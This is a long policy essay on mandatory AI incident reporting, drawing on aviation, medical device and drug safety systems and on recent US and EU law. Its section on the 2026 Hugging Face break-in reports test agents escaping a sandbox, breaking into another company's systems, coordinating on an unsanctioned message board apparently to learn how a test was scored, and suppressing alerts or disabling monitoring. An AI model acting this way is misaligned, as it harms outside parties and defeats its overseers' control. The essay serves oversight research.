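# Aviation, medical device and drug safety reporting as models for AI incident reporting

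## What AI incident reporting requires, and why advocates look to other industries

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording failures of artificial intelligence systems after their release and sending the records to someone outside the company, usually a government agency. Airlines, drug makers and medical device manufacturers have filed such reports for decades, and many people who want AI developers to do the same use those industries as models. People disagree about what developers should hand over. A law could require incident reports, which describe particular failures, usage data, which shows how many people use a system, how much and for what, or both. An agency can learn from incident reports that something went wrong, but it needs usage data to learn how often. Usage data also raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy that a short account of one failure mostly avoids.

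Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and the chatbot answers with an adult dose. If the parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, that is an adverse event, meaning a harm or malfunction that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The definition leaves the cause open because, as in this case, the person may already have been ill. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting is mandatory if the law requires a named party, such as the developer, to file a report, and voluntary if the parent or pharmacist can choose whether to file one. An agency that waits for reports conducts passive surveillance, while one that searches hospital records or chat logs for unreported overdoses conducts active surveillance.

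Suppose that forty such reports arrive in a year. If parents asked the chatbot 10,000 questions about doses that year, one question in 250 led to a report; if they asked ten million, one in 250,000 did. Safety researchers call the number of questions exposure data. Even with it, the agency knows only the rate of reported events, since many parents will never file a report.

### What the law already requires

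Two American states and the European Union have put reporting duties into law.

| Law | Who must report | Reportable event | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 January 2026 |
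| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice, depending on the system |

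The American definition is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), count only if death or bodily injury results. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This kind requires no injury, so the law does cover one type of near miss. The paracetamol overdose fits none of the four, and probably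 would not even if the child died.

New York adopted this definition in the final version of its act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, but kept a much shorter deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, the duty to report incidents applies to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes both laws as leaving small developers out, but this is true only of the heavier duties, which fall on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, the civil penalty also applies only to large developers, and is up to $1 million for a first violation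 and $3 million for each later one, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the American definitions with Europe's, which covers more kinds of harm but excludes near misses. Under the European definition, a serious incident includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system led to the harm only indirectly. The overdose would therefore be reportable if the chatbot qualified as a high-risk system, which an ordinary general-purpose assistant may not. The European Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose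 models with systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so its practical start has probably moved to those dates too. But it is in a separate chapter of the Act, so its formal start date may not have changed.

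Neither American statute requires exposure data, such as counts of users or queries. In both California and New York, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Large developers must also send each state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries need not include exposure data either. Both states keep the incident reports from the public. CalMatters (2025) notes that in California nobody can obtain them through a records request, and that the state may redact what companies call trade secrets even in copies for legislators. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later.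 The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a company's report will have once the California office receives it.

### The general argument for reports

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, make the general case for a government reporting system. They argue that testing before release is not enough, because a general-purpose model is used in more settings than any laboratory can test in advance, and companies that adapt it for their own products can unintentionally weaken its safety features. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same four authors, cites social media as a warning, since no law required the platforms to monitor harms systematically and policymakers reacted only once there was a crisis. The premise that testing will miss some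 harms is hard to dispute, but it supports any kind of monitoring after release, including searches of usage logs, as much as it supports incident reports.

The next premise is that firms know more than regulators. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned publicly about biological risks from advanced AI, but the internal studies behind the warning stayed private. Listed companies mention AI risks in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but in general terms, and some overstate what their AI can do. Like the previous premise, this one is sound but covers more than incidents. Regulators also don't know how many people use a firm's model, or for what, while the firm does.

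Reports are then supposed to narrow the gap. Gailmard and colleagues contrast them with periodic self-assessments, in which a company decides what to call a risk. The event itself triggers an adverse event report, so the company has less discretion. This is the weakest step, because somebody at the company still has to notice the event and decide that it meets the definition. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a developer that relied on its monitors would miss many of them. The deception clause in the American laws also leaves plenty of discretion, since the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

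Another argument for incident reporting is that it costs the government less than licensing or audits. Those require expert staff that agencies do not have, whereas a passive reporting system leaves companies to collect most of the information. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

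To find out how such a system should look, Gailmard and colleagues summarised 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety. They drew design features from these and then compared 11 existing systems, among them the three that advocates mention most: the confidential aviation scheme ASRS and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reporting programmes for medicines and for devices. Anyone who builds a system, they conclude, must settle six things:

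- which events people must or may report;
- what information a report contains and how people submit it;
- who must report and who may;
- how quickly;
- who receives the information and what they do with it;
- which penalties and protections induce people to comply.

According to the comparison table, three of the 11 systems rely on mandatory reports, four on voluntary ones, and four on both. The table records how the systems are designed but not their results, so it cannot show whether systems with one feature prevent more harm than systems without it. The recommendations are based on the 21 studies and the authors' judgement.

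Under their tiered proposal, the law should at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, or security breaches. The duty should fall on the core developers, who understand the systems best. Users and companies that build on a model could report lesser harms voluntarily, and firms that report promptly and honestly could receive some protection from punishment. The duty should start narrow because a vague or sweeping one would flood the agency with trivial reports and encourage companies to comply superficially. Legislators can widen the duty later, as California did when it amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

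Near the end, the paper concedes that incident reports are little help in judging the size of a risk without base rates, such as how widely a model is deployed or how common a type of prompt is. It calls access to usage statistics "essential" for interpreting incidents but lists the matter among the problems it leaves unresolved. The paper makes the most developed general argument for incident reports, and its concession that they are not enough on their own matters a great deal for the dispute over usage data.

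### Where the proposals differ

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) is an earlier and more ambitious plan. It proposes three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups outside the mandate, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. A central authority would set minimum requirements that every agency could adapt. The design draws on the problems other sectors had. In American healthcare, relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare across systems. Transport did better, and Dixon and Frase emphasise its investigative boards, which look for the root causes of accidents. They recommend a similar independent agency for AI. This would be a substantial addition, because a report that nobody investigates may establish little about what happened.

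The two plans also differ in breadth. Sidhu and colleagues report that Dixon and Frase, in a later paper, argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses, regardless of severity. The case for breadth is that some harms look trivial individually and serious only in aggregate. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong doses to thousands of parents would never meet a threshold of 50 casualties from a single incident. Gailmard and colleagues accept part of this concern, conceding that a narrow start could direct scarce resources towards speculative harms, but they think the burden of a broad duty is worse. Nobody has yet run either scheme for AI long enough to settle the disagreement.

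In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) are more cautious about recommending any single design. They examined nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and sorted reporting systems by seven dimensions, including the policy goal, who reports to whom, and whether reporters stay anonymous. Their most useful finding is that few systems achieve both learning, so that others avoid the same failure, and accountability, so that someone answers for the harm, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator and concern severe harm. Near misses are much more common and usually go to voluntary schemes. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1%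 caused major harm. On this view, a mandate limited to severe events, like California's, will collect little of the material from which other industries learn most.

Wei and Heim also give a reason to doubt that the public will fill the gap by reporting to the government. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had trouble with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. The parent in the example would most likely complain to the company that runs the chatbot. Unless the law requires that company to pass complaints on, the agency may never hear of them.

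The fourth proposal, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), has had the most direct influence on law. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, and the legislature refers to it in the opening findings of SB 53. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms, requiring reports from developers while accepting voluntary ones from users, and sharing reports with whichever agency has the relevant expertise. This is close to the plan of Gailmard and colleagues, but the agreement should not count as independent confirmation because the two documents share contributors. Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence belonged to the California report's writing group, and Daniel Ho was a senior adviser.

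The California report is more open about the difficulties than most advocacy. It cites evidence of poor compliance even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory, and suggests that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. It describes reporting as comparatively cheap, but also mentions an estimate that ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reports to the federal cybersecurity agency would cost billions of dollars. It also suggests that a developer could win exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. This fits badly with the rest of the report. The case for reporting supposes that testing before release misses the risks that matter, and if it does, good test results are a poor reason to exempt a developer.

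### What an analogy has to show

All four proposals draw on other industries, and Wei and Heim chose their industries because these already had robust reporting regimes. That is a reasonable way to collect designs but a poor way to find out whether reporting makes an industry safer, because it leaves out industries without such regimes. An analogy with another industry can support mandatory AI incident reporting only if it meets three conditions.

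A reporting system used as a model for AI must reduce harm or uncover hazards that would otherwise stay hidden. A large number of reports doesn't show that it does either. There is better evidence for data breach laws. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general.

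The reporting system's design must also explain the industry's success. An industry may have grown safer because of better equipment or strict licensing while nobody used its reports. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari's study found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. This is about as close as this literature comes to isolating the effect of a single design feature.

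Finally, the design will work for AI only if AI shares the conditions it depends on, which American railways did not. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation scheme, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may resemble rail more than aviation in this respect, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models.

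A voluntary system that meets all three conditions is a good reason to set up a voluntary system for AI, but a much weaker reason to make reporting mandatory. Likewise, a duty to share usage data needs support from an industry where regulators had exposure figures and could use them to draw conclusions that reports alone did not allow.

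## Aviation: NASA's confidential reports and the AI proposals modelled on them

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary, confidential scheme through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in flying to NASA, the American space agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the programme in April 1975, and NASA agreed to run it that August. Several proposals for AI incident reporting name ASRS as their model. However, some accounts of it are wrong about legal protection and accidents, on which much of the comparison with AI depends.

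### One report from start to finish

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls filing a report. While Accascina was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. Accascina thought the controller had given clearance to enter Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport, but the controller had said to remain clear of it. The aircraft flew through a corner of the zone. Nothing else happened, but entering without clearance breaks FAA rules.

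Anyone can file a report, including mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular explaining the agency's policy, sets no general deadline for reports. But a reporter who wants protection from penalties must file within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have learned of it.

The report goes to NASA because the FAA concluded that a third party could keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA says its analysts are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active and retired pilots. A strip on the report carries the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to ask for more information. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes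 anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards only after removing these details. Anyone can read the anonymized reports in an online database, and NASA shares lessons from them in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Two separate rules protect the reporter. A federal regulation forbids the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA could not have punished Accascina based on the report, but it could still have opened a case if a controller had noticed the aircraft. The second rule would then have applied. Under that rule, the FAA may still find that a pilot committed a violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the report was on time, and the FAA has not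 found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The new finding would presumably make the pilot ineligible for this protection for the next five years.

| What the report describes | Does NASA remove names? | Can the FAA use the report to enforce its rules? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation | Yes | No | Yes, on the conditions above |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | No |
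| Violation that reveals a lack of competence | Yes | No | No |
| Accident | No, and NASA sends it to accident investigators and the FAA | Yes | No |
| Crime | No, and NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | No |

Secondary accounts tend to overstate this protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, for instance, says reporters have "codified immunity from enforcement action" and a statutory waiver of penalties. The ban on using reports is in a regulation, but the waiver is an FAA policy in a circular without the force of law, and it removes the penalty rather than the enforcement action. Neither stops an injured passenger from suing or an employer from dismissing the pilot.

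### Accidents go to a different agency

Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigating agency, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. Filing with ASRS does not fulfil that duty, and NASA asks people not to send it accident reports. NTSB investigators examine wreckage and flight recorders, interview the people involved and publish what they find. ASRS analysts can question a reporter while the analysts still have the reporter's identification strip, but they do not carry out this kind of investigation.

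People who borrow from aviation often confuse ASRS with the NTSB's accident investigations. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which introduces an AI scheme discussed below, describes ASRS as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but ASRS excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar mistake in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Boitano named ASRS as the model and then compared the software around an AI agent to a flight recorder, but the NTSB, not ASRS, works from flight recorders.

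The confusion matters because the two systems are precedents for different kinds of law. Reporting to the NTSB is compulsory, covers serious harm and leads to an investigation, so it is some precedent for a duty to report serious AI failures. ASRS is a precedent for a confidential channel alongside such a duty.

It is hard to say how much either part has improved safety. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, attribute much of commercial aviation's large safety improvement over decades to shared incident databases. But their example is the NTSB's public record, and the claim does not isolate what ASRS contributed. Aircraft and training also improved over the same period. ASRS does uncover hazards that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a clearance that sounds like its opposite when the radio cuts out, but this does not show how many collisions it has prevented.

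The example of ASRS also doesn't support a duty to share usage data. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would not give the rate of mistakes, because pilots choose whether to file, and those who suspect that a controller saw their mistake have the most reason to. An analyst doesn't need to know how often pilots mishear the phrase to learn from Accascina's report that it is ambiguous.

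### What the AI proposals borrow

Sean McGregor, who described the AI Incident Database in a 2021 paper, launched it with aviation's shared records explicitly in mind. It collects alleged harms and near harms involving AI so that engineers and product managers can avoid repeating them. Members of the public submit news stories, and editors review them. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, according to Richards and colleagues. The database shares aviation's openness, but it gives engineers who know why a system failed no particular reason to report, and it has neither confidential first-hand accounts like those NASA receives nor official investigations like the NTSB's.

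*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the Federation of American Scientists, is closer to ASRS. It proposes a voluntary national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and, like NASA, cannot punish the people who would report to it. Companies, researchers and the public could report both harms and hazards that might plausibly lead to harm. The form would require very little information, and reporters could choose to identify themselves only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The plan would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

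Robusto repeated the proposal in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a January 2025 memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Robusto helped write both documents, so they are effectively one proposal from two publishers. The later memo puts more weight on legislation, on the ground that only a statute can guarantee confidentiality.

Both memos adopt ASRS's neutral recipient and anonymity but not the rest of its legal protection. Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution against organisations that came forward. Few company lawyers would advise a client to rely on that assurance. It is much weaker than the protection pilots have, because the FAA has bound itself not to use their reports.

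The most recent proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in September.

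Members of SAFE would have to report certain near misses and any AI system that breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Good intentions or a belief that the target was a simulation would not exempt them from reporting. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

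Joining SAFE is thus voluntary, but members must follow strict rules, and its rules on evidence resemble accident investigation more than ASRS. It offers almost no legal protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour, a rule that would shield a company from the consequences of what it discloses. According to TinyFish, the draft provides that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff could demand the records that a member had preserved for SAFE. The alliance is relying instead on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", which may be true of the members, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined.

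Accascina supports SAFE but thinks it lacks a counterpart to NASA. The participating organisations would run SAFE, with governments only as observers, and companies might keep a lesson private because it embarrasses them. Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company concerned could not decide alone.

### Where the comparison strains

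ASRS is voluntary, so its record is not evidence that compelling people to report works. Supporters of a mandate can point instead to aviation's compulsory notifications to the NTSB, but that example favours a duty limited to serious harm. ASRS gives no support for compelling people to report near misses, because it gets those reports by promising anonymity and leniency. A purely voluntary scheme for AI would also be risky, since few railway companies joined when their regulator copied ASRS.

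A harder problem is that pilots, unlike AI companies, have licences to lose. In a reader comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the leniency that pilots get. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without any report, whereas a body overseeing AI would depend on what companies chose to reveal. Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that SAFE would at least create a common record. Flores's second point weakens the comparison more than the first, because a waiver of penalties only helps those who might otherwise get caught.

 

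One reply is that companies need not be the only reporters, since their employees and outside researchers also find failures. These people have no licence to protect, but employees may fear retaliation and researchers may fear legal action. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems never report them, partly because the law does not protect independent testing. The paper offers wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. For employees, both hub memos propose a ban on retaliation. Either measure would help, but ASRS provides no evidence of this because its rules restrain only the FAA.

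Aviation also has trained investigators and common standards. Richards and colleagues found that AI incident databases have no such investigators and rely on news stories that seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to learn from. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began to record official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. AI incident reporting also lacks common standards. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes organisations that collect different information and classify harms in incompatible ways. It offers a common reporting form, which can make reports comparable but cannot replace an investigation into what went wrong.

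In 2016 Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and other industries, argued that healthcare had copied aviation's collection of reports but neglected the investigation that made them useful. AI incident reporting could easily repeat the mistake, since a database is much cheaper than a staff of investigators. But Macrae's later work suggests that investigation can succeed with AI. In a 2022 study of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Official investigators had already published detailed reports on that crash, as Richards and colleagues point out, and most incidents in the AI database have nothing comparable.

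### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

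Hugging Face could report the attack, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. But a victim can describe only what reached its own servers. OpenAI had the records of what the agents did before that, and it announced the incident on 21 July. Because nobody was hurt, California's reporting law probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state, unless the clause on deceptive models applied. SAFE's draft, published two weeks later, would cover such an attack, but only for members.

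A rule copied from ASRS would have given OpenAI very little protection. An actual break-in is more like an accident than a near miss, and might also be a crime, so the agency would have forwarded the report with the names attached. OpenAI might also have failed the requirement that the violation be inadvertent, because California alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A waiver would have covered only penalties, but California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

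Such a rule could have done more good before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. An engineer who noticed could have filed a confidential report then, though it would have been hard to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots might mishear a clearance, but so few companies run tests of this kind that the description alone could identify the employer.

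No agency like the NTSB took charge afterwards. OpenAI investigated itself, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, also investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. A bare report could not supply this kind of explanation. Unlike the NTSB, however, a private evaluator depends on a company for access.

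California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. One disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and another found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Lawyers at other laboratories may well conclude from the suit that publishing less is safer.

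The suit also gives a reason to distrust voluntary disclosure. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and will keep cooperating. If the allegations are right, OpenAI did not hand over the full record even under subpoena, and it would have disclosed less if reporting had been voluntary.

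The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating reporting from liability under the EU AI Act, which would address the fear that reports become evidence. If lawmakers followed ASRS, an authority could not use a company's report against it but could still act on what it learned elsewhere. California could then have sued over the break-in using Hugging Face's records, and the protection would not have covered research that OpenAI chose to publish. The drawback is in cases with no outside victim to raise the alarm, where the company's own report may be the only evidence. Keeping that report out of court could leave the state with no case.

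## Medical devices: the FDA's MAUDE database and its 2025 draft guidance on AI

American law requires medical device makers to tell the FDA when a product may have killed or seriously injured someone. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). This system is a precedent for legally requiring companies to report incidents, whereas pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary. Hundreds of the devices on sale contain AI, so the reports also allow a direct test of the analogy between medical devices and AI.

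### Who must report, and what becomes public

The rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Who | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public |
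| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; malfunctions, to the manufacturer only | 30 days |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device | 10 working days |
| Doctors, patients and anyone else | Any problem they choose to report | None |

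The malfunction rule makes some near misses reportable. If a heart monitor's alarm fails but nobody is hurt because a nurse is standing beside the patient, the manufacturer must still report the failure. This rule is a better precedent for requiring AI developers to report near misses than aviation's confidential scheme is.

Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets and anything that identifies the patient, the reporter or the hospital. The public can still see the product, the manufacturer, the type of event and a written account of what happened. Filing a device report is not an admission of fault, but the FDA, unlike the aviation regulator, does not promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases.

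The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it launched in March 2026 to hold reports on every product it regulates. The agency said device reports would move there by the end of May, but it is unclear whether they have. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, wrote in early June that the move was complete. But in late July the FDA still said the device data "will become available" in the new system, and The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) described MAUDE that month as updated monthly. The change does not affect what companies must report, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

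### A legal duty, unevenly enforced

Advocates cite the device system mainly because companies are required to take part. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They would presumably file far fewer if reporting were voluntary, since each report is a public record of a problem with their own product.

Even so, compliance is inconsistent. RAPS describes a study of three and a half years of reports, published in the medical journal *The BMJ* and led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis. Nearly 30% of the reports were late or lacked the dates needed to tell whether they were on time.

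From 1997 to 2019, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme also let some companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and the agency left the spreadsheets out of MAUDE. It ended the programme, citing transparency. However, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer BMJ study, which found that manufacturers have increasingly relied on summary reports under exemptions that the FDA never made public. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly described several events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

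A requirement to report AI incidents could weaken in the same way if the agency in charge could quietly grant exemptions. Outsiders would find this harder to notice in California and New York, where AI incident reports are secret.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tests the analogy most directly. It matches MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices on the FDA's AI list that the agency cleared in the same years. The dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports, an average of little more than one report per device over 14 years.

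Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a bioMérieux instrument that identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other is a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The four most reported types of product account for 82%. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of events, but the report counts in their table rule this out.

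Report counts don't show which products are the most dangerous. The manufacturers of these products may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE has no data on how much each device is used, so nobody can tell how many reports to expect. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as testing with expired strips. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

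The reports are also hard to interpret. Manufacturers classified 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, and neither family blamed the device. In one injury report, a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow missed a patient's disease because an analyst made a mistake, not because the software failed. Babic and colleagues consider all three reports misclassified. That seems right for the deaths but doubtful for the injury, because Part 803 also covers harm from human error.

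The AI reports often lack basic information. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. None of the AI reports gives the type of place where the event happened, such as a hospital or a home, even though AI may work well in one clinic and badly in another. The missing locations probably have more to do with the form than with careless reporting, because the location field is in a section that hospitals and importers fill in, and manufacturers file nearly all the reports.

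Even poor reports might be worth collecting if they pointed to dangerous devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices. By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of them: 14 of the 52 with a MAUDE report (27%) and 29 of the 851 without one (3%). A report is therefore a warning sign, although the comparison does not show whether the reports preceded the recalls or resulted from them. But the researchers found no MAUDE report for about two thirds of the recalled devices, and neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice for 22 of the 43. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some.

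*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023 and found adverse event reports for 5.2% of them, a lower rate than for devices without AI. This may be because AI devices are safer, or because doctors and patients are less likely to notice when they fail.

### Failures that nobody reports

An AI device can get worse without breaking, because a change in the data it receives, called data drift, can alter its performance. Software that reads scans, for example, might perform differently after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients, even though the software itself hasn't changed.

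Suppose that such software finds 90% of cancers when it goes on sale and only 80% two years later. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, it used to miss 10 cancers and now misses 20. Each extra miss looks like the misses that were expected from the start. If the patients are spread evenly over 20 hospitals, each hospital sees five cancers. The chance that the software misses at least one of the five rises from 41% to 67%, so a radiologist who discovers a single miss learns very little about whether the software has got worse. To detect the decline, somebody has to pool results from many hospitals and compare the software's readings with the patients' later diagnoses.

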